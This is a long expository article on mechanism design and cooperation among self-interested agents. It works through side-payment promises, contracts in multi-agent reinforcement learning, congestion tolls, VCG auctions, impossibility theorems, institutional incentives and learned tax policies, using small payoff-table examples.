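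The problem arises because each agent's choice affects the other. Jackson and Wilkie show that promises support the efficient outcome when only one agent's choice affects the other, as when a steel mill's output affects a laundry. Suppose agent 1 received a fixed payoff of 4 for keeping the machine and 1 for yielding it, regardless of agent 2's job. Agent 2 could then no longer lower agent 1's fallback to 3. The solo payoffs would be 4 and 9, which total exactly 13, so promises would support the best outcome.

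Jackson and Wilkie prove that with three or more agents, promises can support any outcome that is at least as good for everyone as some equilibrium of the original game. With three agents, one can commit to avoiding an action by promising a large sum $M$ to each of the other two if it takes that action. To cancel that commitment, one of the others would have to promise back $2M$ while being owed only $M$. Two agents can bring in a bystander as the third, much as buyers and sellers put deposits in escrow. However, all the original equilibria survive as well, so in keep-or-yield the agents could still end up at (4, 1). The argument also assumes that agents don't team up, since two of the three acting together could undo the third one's commitments.

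Contracts can also make collusion easier, as in the earlier case of the two sellers. Two firms that compete on price can sustain the monopoly price when each promises to pay its rival half the monopoly profit if it undercuts that rival. Jackson and Wilkie model firms that choose quantities instead. They find that promises cannot sustain full collusion in that model, and they remark that this is good for society.

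### Small promises and a right to stop

Jackson and Wilkie let each agent make a binding promise of any amount without the others' consent. Tewolde and colleagues describe later work that instead makes agents promise in small steps or requires them to accept a contract before it takes effect. The order of offers may matter too. Jackson and Wilkie expected little from sequential offers as long as each agent could respond, but *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that two agents can support a certain kind of efficiency more often when they take turns than when they promise simultaneously.

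Geffner and colleagues use small steps. Their protocol has a cap $\delta$ and runs as follows:

1. Each agent promises payments for any outcomes it likes, up to a total of $\delta$ per outcome. It can promise the money to other agents or promise to destroy it.
2. Everyone sees the promises, which are binding, and the payoff table changes accordingly.
3. The agents vote on whether to continue. If all of them agree, they return to step 1.
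4. If anyone votes to stop, they play the game with all the promises made so far.

In keep-or-yield, suppose the cap is 0.5 and the agents aim for (8, 5). In each of 14 rounds, agent 2 promises agent 1 another 0.5 for the outcome in which agent 1 yields and agent 2 takes the large job. After the last round, the promise totals 7, and both agents vote to stop and play that outcome. If either agent departs from the plan before then, both immediately vote to stop, agent 1 keeps the machine, and agent 2 takes the small job.

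This threat is credible because (Keep, Small) remains an equilibrium throughout. Without extra promises, agent 1 would lose 4 by switching to Yield and agent 2 would lose 1 by switching to Large. One agent's promises in a single round can reduce either loss by at most 0.5, so neither agent can destroy the punishment before the other votes to stop. Quitting leads to the punishment, which gives agent 2 only 1 instead of the 5 it gets by finishing. This deters agent 2 from quitting halfway, when it has promised only 3.5 and would get 8.5 from the better outcome. The cap also rules out the earlier trick, which needed a promise of more than 1 to make the small job unattractive.

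The promises must apply only to the outcome the agents want. If agent 2 promised the money for yielding in any outcome, Yield would become dominant once the promise exceeded 4. This would remove the punishment, so agent 2 would have no reason to raise the promise to 7.

*Theorem.* Let $s$ be a non-degenerate Nash equilibrium of a finite game whose highest total payoff is $W$. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be any payoffs that add up to $W$ and satisfy $x_i > u_i(s)$ for every agent $i$. Then for some cap $\delta > 0$, the protocol has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that gives each agent $i$ the payoff $x_i$.

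The requirement that everybody strictly gain applies after payments, so the theorem covers keep-or-yield. It allows any division of 13 that gives agent 1 more than 4 and agent 2 more than 1.

*Non-degenerate* means that slightly changing the payoffs can't make the equilibrium disappear. If nobody randomises, it means that each agent would strictly lose by switching to another action. With randomisation, the equilibrium conditions must also pin down the probabilities in a way that survives small changes. Geffner and colleagues give an example in which this fails:

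| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | (5, 5) | (0, 5) | (0, 0) |
| **Agent 1: B** | (5, 0) | (9, 2) | (7, 1) |
| **Agent 1: C** | (0, 0) | (1, 7) | (6, 6) |

Both agents would like to move from (5, 5) to (6, 6). But if agent 2 plays A, agent 1 gets 5 from either A or B. Agent 1 can make B its better choice by promising to destroy a tiny amount of its own payoff at (5, 5), and a tiny promise to agent 2 at (0, 5) stops agent 2 from reversing this. Agent 1 then votes to stop. However small the cap is, the agents end up at (9, 2), so agent 2 loses 3 because contracts were available.

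If agents can destroy money but not transfer it, they can still reach any outcome that is strictly better for everyone than an equilibrium, by making the alternatives less attractive. This works in a prisoner's dilemma but not in keep-or-yield, where no outcome is better than the equilibrium for both agents.

The theorem describes what the agents can achieve in equilibrium, but they may do something else. In keep-or-yield with a small enough cap, they can also promise nothing, vote to stop and play (4, 1), because neither can change the result alone. Even if they want to do better, agent 1 may aim for (11, 2) and agent 2 for (5, 8). Geffner and colleagues suggest a default division of the gain in case the agents haven't agreed on one. They also argue that when people's incentives align, they tend to avoid outcomes that are worse for everyone, and that bad results can't be far from the original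 equilibrium, since anyone can stop after the first round. These are reasonable grounds for optimism, but they don't prove that the agents will reach a total of 13. The convergence theorem for trades gives a stronger guarantee, but only because it assumes that the agents carry out a beneficial deal whenever one exists.

The number of rounds in the protocol's general construction is proportional to the number of agents, the largest payoff and the largest number of actions, and inversely proportional to the cap. The proof shows that a suitable cap exists but doesn't give a useful value for it. Agents must also know each other's payoffs exactly, and Geffner and colleagues think private information would need a different approach.

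A simpler design would let the agents vote at the end on whether to keep all the promises or void them all. Agent 2 could then promise 7 in a single step, and both agents would vote to void everything if it promised anything else. Geffner and colleagues show that this design achieves the same divisions without the exception for degenerate equilibria, but they consider it unrealistic for agents to be able to annul each other's binding contracts. That power is more realistic when the agents are programs and a designer writes the rules.

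### One proposer and a veto

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) gives software agents that kind of veto. The agents learn by trial and error which actions bring them reward, a method called *reinforcement learning*. They play a *Markov game*, which moves through a series of states. In each state every agent acts, and their actions determine their rewards and the probability of each possible next state.

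Before the game starts, one agent proposes a contract and the others accept or refuse it. If everyone accepts, the contract adds a transfer $\theta_i$ to each agent's reward $r_i$ at every step:

$$r_i'(s,a) = r_i(s,a) + \theta_i(s,a), \qquad \sum_i \theta_i(s,a) = 0,$$

where $s$ is the state and $a$ lists everyone's actions. The transfers sum to zero, so the contract can change the total only by changing what the agents do. If anyone refuses, the agents play the original game.

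*Theorem.* If the game is fully observable and the agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises total welfare.

This result holds for every equilibrium, so it is stronger than the theorem about small promises, which guarantees only that at least one such equilibrium exists. The idea of the proof is easiest to see with two agents. Let $W$ be the best total and $v$ be what the responder gets after refusing a contract. Assume that $v$ doesn't depend on which contract it refused, which is true if agents choose their actions based only on the current state of the game.

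*Proof idea.* The responder can always refuse, so it never gets less than $v$. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, the proposer can offer a contract that specifies the best joint plan and gives the responder $v + \varepsilon$. An agent that departs from the plan must pay the other a fine larger than anything it could gain, so both will follow the plan. The responder accepts because it gains $\varepsilon$, and the proposer gets $W - v - \varepsilon$. Since this works for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the proposer must get at least $W - v$ in equilibrium. The two payoffs can't total more than $W$, so the responder gets exactly $v$ and the proposer exactly $W - v$.

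The same reasoning works with more agents if they answer one after another. If they answered at the same time, two of them might refuse a good contract only because each expected the other to refuse it.

The proof also shows that the responder gets exactly $v$ and the proposer gets the rest. In keep-or-yield, the result is (4, 9) if agent 2 proposes and (12, 1) if agent 1 does. Both total 13, but the right to propose is worth 8 to either agent, the entire welfare gap. If a coin toss decided who proposes, the expected payoffs would be (8, 5), the same as under the contract with a payment of 7, but the agent that lost the toss would still gain nothing from the contract.

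Christoffersen and colleagues find that the welfare guarantee can fail when several agents have the right to propose contracts. A similar problem arises in Jackson and Wilkie's model when both agents write promises. If agent 1 had a veto, agent 2 could not push it down to 3.1 as in the earlier example, because agent 1 would refuse and keep its 4.

Later work has looked for fairer contracts directly. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) studies a principal that offers contracts to learning agents who differ in ways it can't see. The principal offers every agent the same contract and aims for fairness between them without giving up total welfare. Fairness among the agents is a separate matter from how welfare is divided between them and the principal.

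### What the contract can observe

A contract can fine an agent for departing from the plan only if someone can detect the departure. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore require departures to be detectable, which full observability ensures. Partial observation is sometimes enough. If the enforcer in keep-or-yield can see only whether agent 1 yields, a payment of 7 for yielding still works, because agent 2 will choose the large job on its own. If the enforcer can see only which job agent 2 takes, no contract works, because any payment would be the same whether agent 1 kept the machine or yielded it, and agent 1 would still do better by keeping it.

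*Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a richer set of possible contracts leads to higher welfare even when agents observe only part of the situation. In Jackson and Wilkie's public-good example, by contrast, allowing more kinds of promises destroyed the efficient result. The results differ because of who must consent. When one agent proposes a contract and the others can refuse, a new kind of contract takes effect only if it suits all of them.

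A binding contract needs a way to enforce payments as well as observe actions. Jackson and Wilkie assume a third party, such as a court, that can see the actions, and mention reputation and deposits as other ways to enforce agents' promises. In a simulation, the designer can write the transfers into the agents' rewards. Agents that work for different companies would need something closer to a court or an escrow service. The deposits might have to be large, because the fine in the proof must exceed whatever an agent could gain by cheating. An agent with little money may therefore be unable to back a contract, even though it would never actually pay the fine under that contract.

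### Experiments with learning agents

Christoffersen and colleagues tested whether learning programs would find good contracts. Their simulations included one-move games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and longer games about traffic, pollution and a shared resource that agents can exhaust. They used groups of 2, 4 and 8 agents. For comparison, they trained selfish agents without contracts and agents that jointly maximised total welfare. With contracts available, standard algorithms of the time learned socially optimal behaviour, while selfish agents without contracts did not. The scores appear only in bar charts, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the exact size of the gain.

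Learning to use contracts is harder than one would expect from the theorem. An agent can't judge a contract until it has learned how everyone behaves under it, and it gets no practice under contracts that somebody always refuses. Haupt and colleagues addressed this with a method from multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act well under many weightings of its goals. They describe the choice of a contract set as a trade-off between exploration and exploitation, because a larger set contains better contracts but gives the agents more to search through.

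The search can become enormous if a contract specifies a transfer for every combination of actions. Eight agents with five actions each have 390,625 combinations in every state. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) cites this complexity as a reason for agents to exchange fixed shares of their rewards instead. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes other simplifications. In one, two agents each propose a joint action, and if their proposals match, they must follow it for the next step. In another, agents buy and sell stakes in each other's future rewards.

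*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) studies how much reward agents need to exchange. Suppose each of two agents gives the other a share $e$ of its reward. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, an agent facing a cooperator gets 2 by cooperating and $3(1-e)$ by defecting. Facing a defector, it gets $3e$ by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is dominant when $e$ exceeds one third, so the agents can keep almost two thirds of their own rewards.

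In keep-or-yield, agent 1 needs a larger share to agree to the exchange than is needed to make the best outcome stable. If agent 2 takes the large job, agent 1 gets $1 + 11e$ by yielding and $3 - 3e$ by keeping the machine, so it prefers to yield once the share $e$ is above 1/7, or about 14%. But at that share it gets only about 2.6, compared with 4 without the exchange. It gains from the agreement only if $1 + 11e > 4$, which requires $e$ above 3/11, or about 27%.

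At a share of one half, the agents divide every total equally, getting 6.5 each at the best outcome and 2.5 each at (Keep, Small). Both outcomes are equilibria, so the agents still have to coordinate on the better one. Jackson and Wilkie note that such an agreement would also make further promises harmless, because each agent now does best exactly when the total is highest. If agent 2 promised agent 1 an extra 2.1 for yielding when agent 2 takes the small job, agent 1 would always yield, agent 2 would take the large job, and agent 2 would never owe the 2.1. Jackson and Wilkie leave open whether agents would sign such an agreement, since each would bargain over the shares knowing which promises it could make if the talks failed.

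## Taxes, subsidies and auctions set by a designer

A contract works only if the agents agree to it. A designer with the power to tax and subsidise, such as a government or a platform operator, can change the agents' payoffs without their consent.

### Charging agents for the harm they do

In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou argued for taxing an activity by the amount of harm it does to others, so that whoever decides on it takes the harm into account. On a road the harm is delay. If $u$ is the traffic on road $f$ and $c_f(u)$ is the travel time, a little more traffic slows everyone already there at the rate $c_f'(u)$. The matching charge is the *marginal-cost toll*,

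$$\tau_f(u) = u\,c_f'(u).$$

In the earlier two-road example, when a fraction $x$ of the drivers use the second road, the trip there takes $x$ hours and the toll is equivalent to another $x$ hours. Drivers compare this total of $2x$ hours with the fixed hour on the first road, so they split evenly, and the average travel time falls from 60 minutes to 45.

*Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) gives the general argument for a continuous flow of drivers. At equilibrium such a flow minimises the sum, over all roads, of the area under the curve of what a driver bears in time and tolls. With marginal-cost tolls that sum is

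$$\sum_f \int_0^{y_f} \big[c_f(u) + u\,c_f'(u)\big]\,du = \sum_f y_f\,c_f(y_f),$$

where $y_f$ is the traffic on road $f$. The right side is everyone's total travel time, so selfish drivers end up minimising it. The argument needs the toll to stay level or rise with traffic.

The toll by itself makes no driver better off. A driver on the second road now travels for half an hour and pays a toll worth another half hour, which is as bad as the old trip. The other drivers still take an hour. The whole gain, worth an average of 15 minutes per driver, is the toll revenue. If the operator shares the revenue equally, everyone gains. If it keeps the money, total welfare still rises, but only because the total includes the operator's gain.

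The same toll can do harm when there are only a few drivers. Suppose two drivers each live beside a short road that takes 10 minutes for one driver and 20 minutes each for two. Each can reach the other's road by a 19-minute detour. If each is using the other's road, both spend 29 minutes. A driver who switched back to the near road would have to share it, which would take 20 minutes plus a toll equivalent to 10 minutes for the delay to the other driver. That total of 30 is more than 29, so neither switches, and together they spend 58 minutes instead of 20. Without the toll, switching back would take only 20 minutes, so either driver would do it.

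As the detour approaches 20 minutes, the ratio approaches 3. Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, show that 3 is the worst case for marginal-cost tolls when travel times rise linearly with the number of drivers. With no toll, the worst case is 2.5. Marginal-cost tolls always make the best outcome an equilibrium, but they can also make bad outcomes equilibria. Paccagnan and colleagues also calculate which tolls minimize the worst case when each road's toll can depend only on that road, and these tolls lower it to 2.012. On a fixed network, the problem shrinks as the number of drivers grows.

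Keep-or-yield has the same problem. When agent 1 keeps the machine, it lowers agent 2's payoff by 12 if agent 2 takes the large job and by nothing if agent 2 takes the small one. Charging agent 1 for this harm lowers its payoff at (Keep, Large) from 3 to −9, which makes (Yield, Large) an equilibrium. But (Keep, Small) carries no charge and remains an equilibrium too.

A flat tax on Keep avoids this if it is large enough. With a tax between 2 and 4, both outcomes are equilibria. Above 4, agent 1 yields whatever agent 2 does, so the tax of 5 from the earlier example leaves (Yield, Large) as the only equilibrium. Because agent 1 never keeps the machine, the tax raises no money to compensate it for ending up with 1 instead of 4. Agent 1 would accept the arrangement freely only if somebody paid it at least 3. If it can take its machine elsewhere, the designer has to find that money, most obviously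 from agent 2's gain of 11.

Subsidies can also lower welfare. *Cities at Play* (Gairing, Vetta and Zhao, 2026) describes two identical neighbourhoods that are pleasant when half full and miserable when empty or crowded. Residents split evenly between them, and total welfare is 1. Then the city slightly improves one neighbourhood. Residents move there one after another until everyone is crowded into it, and total welfare falls almost to zero. Improving the other neighbourhood by the same amount restores welfare.

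Gairing and colleagues prove that well-chosen investments costing at most $0.81\varepsilon^2$ of the best attainable welfare can guarantee a share $\varepsilon$ of that welfare at every equilibrium. Securing a tenth of the best welfare costs at most 0.81% of it. The bound grows with the square of the target, reaching about 20% for half the best welfare and 81% for all of it. They also give cases in which the cost must be at least $0.12\varepsilon^2$ of the best welfare.

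### Promises that the designer need not pay

In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) consider a designer that can only promise payments for certain outcomes, and the agents believe its promises. It cannot tax, forbid anything or change the rules. In their example, two agents each choose a fast or a slow machine.

| | Agent 2: Fast | Agent 2: Slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: Fast** | (3, 3), total 6 | (6, 4), total 10 |
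| **Agent 1: Slow** | (4, 6), total 10 | (2, 2), total 4 |

The designer wants the two agents to use different machines. It promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast machine, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. Choosing the fast machine is now a dominant strategy for agent 1, and choosing the slow one is dominant for agent 2. They end up on different machines, so the designer pays nothing.

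In general, the least the designer must actually pay to secure an outcome $z$ is

$$k(z) = \sum_i \max_{x_i}\big[u_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - u_i(z)\big],$$

the sum of what each agent could gain by departing from $z$ alone. The promises only have to make each agent's part in $z$ at least as good as its alternatives in every case, and strictly better in some. Most of them concern cases that never arise.

The price is zero exactly when $z$ is already an equilibrium, so this method suits games with several efficient equilibria. In the choice of standards, the designer can promise agent 1 a payment of 4 if it alone chooses A, and agent 2 a payment of 5 if it alone chooses A. Both then choose A, which gives the full total of 11, and the designer pays nothing because neither agent chose A alone.

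Implementing (Yield, Large) in keep-or-yield costs the designer about 2, because agent 1 could gain 2 by keeping the machine. The designer promises agent 1 slightly more than 2 for yielding if agent 2 takes the large job, and slightly more than 4 for yielding if agent 2 takes the small one. It promises agent 2 slightly more than 1 for taking the large job if agent 1 keeps the machine. Agent 1 then yields and agent 2 takes the large job, so the designer pays only the first promise. Agent 1 ends up with about 3, which is less than it had at the old equilibrium, even though the designer has only added to the payoffs. This happens because the promise to agent 2 ensures that it takes the large job, which reduces agent 1's payoff from keeping the machine from 4 to 3. The designer would have to pay 3 to leave agent 1 no worse off.

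The designer must be able to see what the agents do and know their payoffs well enough to calculate the price, which can be the hard part. Li, Zhang and Zardini (2026), in *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems*, apply the method to a city that wants a robotaxi company and a transit operator to follow a joint plan. The payment is the sum of what each operator would gain by departing from the plan, but calculating each gain requires solving that operator's pricing, routing or timetable problem. In their Manhattan case study, congestion changes which operator is the main source of the misalignment.

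Agents that learn by trial and error may play badly for a while before they respond to promises, so they need a different kind of guarantee. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) studies agents whose average regret, meaning the shortfall from their best fixed strategy, shrinks to zero over time. A designer can steer them to a chosen equilibrium with payments whose average per round also shrinks to zero, but no fixed total budget is enough.

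### Auctions that reward honest reports

Often the designer doesn't know the payoffs and has to ask. The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism*, which William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed between 1961 and 1973, makes honesty the best answer. Each agent $i$ reports a value $v_i(x)$ for every outcome $x$. The designer picks the outcome $x^*$ with the highest total reported value and charges each agent

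$$p_i = \max_x \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(x) - \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(x^*),$$

which is how much better the others could have done if agent $i$ had no say.

Suppose the designer auctions the single item from the first section, which agent 1 values at 4 and agent 2 at 7. Agent 2 wins and pays 4, the value agent 1 would have gotten from the item. Agent 1 pays nothing. Agent 2 could not reduce its payment by bidding less, and it would lose the item if it bid below 4. Agent 1 could win by bidding more than 7, but it would then pay 7 for an item it values at 4.

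*Claim.* No agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

*Proof.* Agent $i$'s payoff is its true value for $x^*$ plus the others' reported values for $x^*$, minus a term that its own report cannot affect. The designer picks the outcome that maximises the sum of all reported values. If agent $i$ reports honestly, that outcome also maximises its own payoff.

Total welfare depends on whether anyone receives the payment. If a seller receives the 4, the total is still 7. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) covers the case in which nobody can receive the money and the mechanism "burns" it. The two agents would then be left with a combined 3, less than the 4 they would have if the designer gave the item to agent 1 for free.

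### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Keep-or-yield shows why it is difficult to hand the money back to the agents. Suppose both agents report their payoffs and let the designer choose their actions. If both report honestly, the designer chooses (Yield, Large). Agent 1 pays nothing, because agent 2 gets its favourite outcome anyway. Agent 2 pays 3, because agent 1 gets 1 instead of the 4 it could have had.

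That payment of 3 would exactly compensate agent 1. But if agent 1 knows it will receive agent 2's payment, it can claim that keeping the machine is worth 10. The reported total for (Keep, Small) is then 11, still below 13, so the designer makes the same choice. Agent 2's payment rises to 9, and agent 1 collects it.

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that this conflict is general. The theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite mentioned earlier is a separate result about a sale between two agents.

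| | Green–Laffont | Myerson–Satterthwaite |
|---|---|---|
| **Setting** | A group chooses among alternatives, and its members may value them in any way | One seller and one buyer, with independent values from overlapping ranges |
| **Honesty** | Best whatever the others report | Best on average if the other side is honest |
| **Money** | Payments always sum to zero | No outside subsidy |
| **Participation** | May be compulsory | Neither side expects to lose by taking part |
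| **Ruled out** | Always choosing the outcome with the highest total | Trading whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's |

In both theorems, each agent's payoff is the value of the outcome to that agent, plus or minus money. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) explains that any rule that always picks the best outcome and makes honesty a dominant strategy must belong to the family that Groves described. In many settings, including decisions about public goods, no rule in that family balances its budget.

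One way around the Green–Laffont theorem is to weaken the requirement that honesty always be an agent's best strategy. In 1979 Kenneth Arrow, and separately Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, designed efficient rules with balanced budgets in which honesty is best only on average, given what each agent knows about the likely values of the others. Another way is to return part of the money. Each agent's refund must depend only on the others' bids, or the agent would have a reason to misreport. Suppose three agents bid 7, 4 and 2 for the item, and each gets back a third of the second-highest bid among the other two. The winner pays 4 and the refunds are 2/3, 2/3 and 4/3, so the agents together lose 4/3 instead of 4. With only two bidders, this rule returns nothing. *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (2016) finds the theorem "not too restrictive" when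 the number of agents is large.

When one agent sells an item to another, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism secures every worthwhile trade but runs at a loss. Suppose agent 1 owns an item it values at 4, and agent 2 values it at 7. Agent 2 pays 4 and agent 1 must receive 7, so somebody else has to add 3, which is the entire gain from the trade.

The theorem also requires the ranges of the two values to overlap, a condition that *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2021) includes in its statement. If everyone knows that the seller's value is below 5 and the buyer's is above 6, a fixed price of 5.5 always produces a trade. If both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a fixed price of 0.5 secures 75% of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite found that the best feasible rule reaches about 84% in this case, by trading only when the buyer's value exceeds the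 seller's by at least 0.25.

The loss can be larger for less convenient distributions. One simple rule tosses a coin to decide which side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. *A Geometric Analysis of Gains from Trade* (2025) reports a 2022 proof that this rule always secures at least 1/3.147 of the possible gains, or about 32%. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best feasible rule always secures at least half, and that no higher share holds for every distribution. The loss shrinks as markets grow, and *The Best of Both Worlds* (Babaioff, Cai and colleagues, 2018) constructs rules that secure a share approaching 100% in markets with many buyers and sellers.

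Neither theorem binds a designer that can read the agents' payoffs directly, as the owner of two warehouse robots can.

### Balanced budgets that leave nobody worse off

In *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026) study a regulator with that kind of knowledge. Each agent $i$ controls a number $x_i$, such as a price or an output, and keeps adjusting it in whichever direction raises its own payoff. The regulator adds a payment $y_i(x)$ to each payoff $u_i(x)$. The payments always sum to zero, and no agent may end up worse off than at the original equilibrium $x^0$. They assume that payoffs are smooth, with diminishing returns to each agent's own choice, and that total welfare has a single peak.

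Write $W(x)$ for total welfare. At the target $\hat x$, the payments must take the form

$$y_i(\hat x) = \eta_i\,[W(\hat x) - W(x^0)] + u_i(x^0) - u_i(\hat x),$$

where the shares $\eta_i$ are not negative and add up to 1. Each agent gets its old payoff plus a share of the gain. In keep-or-yield, equal shares would give each agent 4 more than before, or (8, 5), the same as the contract with a payment of 7. (The theorems themselves concern continuous choices.)

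Away from the target, the payments are simple functions of the agents' choices. Terms proportional to the choices move the equilibrium, squared terms keep it stable, and constants divide the gain among the agents. Yan and colleagues prove that, under conditions on how the agents' payoffs interact, the agents converge to the target even if the regulator doesn't know how fast each one adjusts. The protection against losses applies only at the target, so an agent may lose along the way.

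If the regulator wants the highest total, its target is the peak of $W$. It may instead have another objective, such as a weighted sum that gives some agents priority. With three or more agents, it can then reach the best outcome by that objective among those whose total is at least $W(x^0)$. With two agents, the regulator is more restricted, because whatever one agent pays the other receives. At an equilibrium, a small change in agent 1's choice leaves its own payoff almost unchanged, so any effect on the total falls on agent 2, and vice versa. If small changes in both choices could raise the total, each agent could raise the other's payoff while barely changing its own, and the equilibrium would not be efficient. At a feasible target, therefore, the total must be insensitive to small changes in at least one of the two choices.

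Giving one agent priority can remove everyone's gain. Yan and colleagues call this the *agent priority paradox*, and their two-agent example has payoffs

$$u_1 = -(x_1-4)^2 - x_2^2 + 2x_1x_2, \qquad u_2 = -(x_2-4)^2 - 2x_1x_2.$$

The original equilibrium is $x = (4, 0)$, with payoffs (0, −16). With equal weights the target is (4, 2), where the total is −8, so the agents have a gain of 8 to share. If the regulator gives agent 2 more than about 71% of the weight, the target moves to about (1.17, 2), where the payoffs before payments are −7.3 and −8.7, which again total −16. Agent 2 must then pay agent 1 the full 7.3 it gained to cover agent 1's loss, which returns both to their original payoffs.

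The paradox arises because the weights apply to payoffs before the payments. A regulator that wants to favour agent 2 would do better to maximise the total payoff and set agent 2's share to 1. Agent 2 would then gain the whole 8, and agent 1 would lose nothing.

One market example is a network of 86 firms that lower one another's costs through joint research. Some firms earn less at the target outcome before payments, and taxes on the others make up the difference. When the links have only a weak effect on costs, the firms that lose tend to have many partners, each with few other partners.

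In another example, four firms with similar products compete on price. With the regulator's chosen weights, all four prices rise, in one case from 3.26 to 4.23, while every firm's payoff after payments stays the same. Yan and colleagues suggest using such a scheme to control inflation or deflation. But the model leaves out buyers, as the two sellers' agreement did. Buyers pay more and no firm earns more, so total welfare including buyers falls. A third example accounts for some outsiders' interests by subtracting a pollution charge from the objective. Four firms then cut their output without losing profit, and the two that use clean energy gain market share.

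### Incentives that cost more than they achieve

A tax costs nothing if everyone avoids it, but many incentives have to be paid repeatedly. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) models a population of $N$ agents who tend to copy whoever is doing better. A cooperator gives up $c$ of its own payoff to give another agent $b$, with $b > c$. An institution can spend $\theta$ on each cooperator to raise that agent's payoff by $a\theta$, and can spend $\theta$ on each defector to lower that agent's payoff by $\hat a\theta$.

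Earlier studies of such institutions looked for the cheapest way to reach a given level of cooperation. Nguyen and colleagues instead maximise the agents' payoffs minus the institution's spending. With rewards, each cooperator contributes

$$b - c - (1-a)\theta.$$

The last term is the part of the reward lost in transfer. A punishment of $\theta$ wastes more, $(1+\hat a)\theta$, because the institution pays for it and the defector also loses.

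They prove that the best reward is either zero or close to the amount that offsets the disadvantage of cooperating, $\theta = (c + b/(N-1))/a$. With 100 agents, $b = 2$, $c = 1$ and $a = 0.8$, that amount is about 1.28, and each cooperator then contributes about 0.75 to total welfare instead of 1. If $a$ is below about 0.5, the offsetting reward wastes more than cooperation produces. The best reward is also zero when agents pay little attention to payoffs when deciding whom to copy, because the reward then has little effect on their behavior.

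The cheapest reward that meets a cooperation target can be smaller or larger than the reward that maximises welfare. If the target is high, the institution has to spend past the point where more cooperation is worth the money. If rewards are worth more to their recipients than they cost ($a > 1$), welfare can keep rising with spending long after the population has met the target, because the rewards themselves add to welfare. Only a limited budget would then stop the institution from increasing them.

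Punishment usually does worse than reward. If the two are equally efficient and there are 100 agents, reward gives higher welfare at any level of spending per head as long as $a$ is above about 0.09. The best amount of punishment was usually zero unless the benefit of cooperating was exceptionally large compared with its cost. Nguyen and colleagues used a benefit 25 times the cost to show a case where some punishment was best.

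Their measure of welfare, though, adds up payoffs only while cooperators and defectors coexist, so it leaves out what happens once everyone cooperates. When the reward just offsets the advantage of defecting, neither type does better and the population takes a long time to settle, which in itself raises the measured total. Wasteful incentives can still cost more than they achieve under other measures of welfare, but the exact optimum depends on this one.

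### Tax policies that a program learns

When agents' responses are too complicated for formulas, a designer can search for a good tax by simulation. The best-known attempt is the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2020. Simulated agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for income. They use reinforcement learning to increase their own income and leisure, and a planner uses it to find income-tax rates that increase a measure of social welfare.

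The benchmark is a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which derives the best tax rates from how strongly incomes respond to taxation. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the learned taxes matched the formula in a simple one-step economy where it is known to be optimal. In a four-agent version of the building game, they outperformed the formula by 8% on a sum of utilities that gives more weight to the poor and by 12% on the product of equality and productivity.

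Later work changed both the planner and the agents. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) uses the same building game, with a planner that revises taxes every 100 steps while the agents keep learning. Its method achieved a higher product of equality and productivity than the methods it was compared with. One of those methods raised equality but reduced productivity so much that the product fell. *TaxAgent* (2025) uses a language model as the planner, and its taxes outperformed the three other systems tested, including the Saez formula.

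*LLM Economist* (2025) found the opposite ranking. Its language-model planner raised welfare by 93% over the existing US tax schedule, while a tuned Saez schedule raised it by 114%. The researchers had tuned the Saez schedule by trying small changes, starting from the planner's solution. The Saez formula may therefore have done poorly in other studies partly because researchers fitted it less well to their simulations.

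These percentages are hard to interpret because they are ratios of welfare scores, so they depend on where zero is set on the utility scale. The rankings also hold only for the responses the simulation allows. A simulated worker that can't emigrate, hide income or lobby for a lower rate will look easier to tax than a real one.

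## Designing agents' rewards to follow the global objective

Taxes and auctions take agents' preferences as given. A designer who builds the agents can choose their preferences and so, as Wolpert and Tumer point out, doesn't need auctions or other mechanisms to elicit honest reports.

Suppose one company owns both agents in keep-or-yield. The original payoffs now measure what each agent's work is worth to the company, and each agent pursues whatever reward the company gives it. The simplest reward is a *team reward*, which gives every agent a reward equal to the value of the global objective.

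| | Agent 2: Small | Agent 2: Large |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: Keep** | (5, 5) | (3, 3) |
| **Agent 1: Yield** | (1, 1) | (13, 13) |

(Yield, Large) is now an equilibrium, because an agent that switched actions on its own would cut its reward from 13 to 3 or 1. But (Keep, Small) is still an equilibrium, because the total falls from 5 to 1 if only agent 1 switches and to 3 if only agent 2 does.

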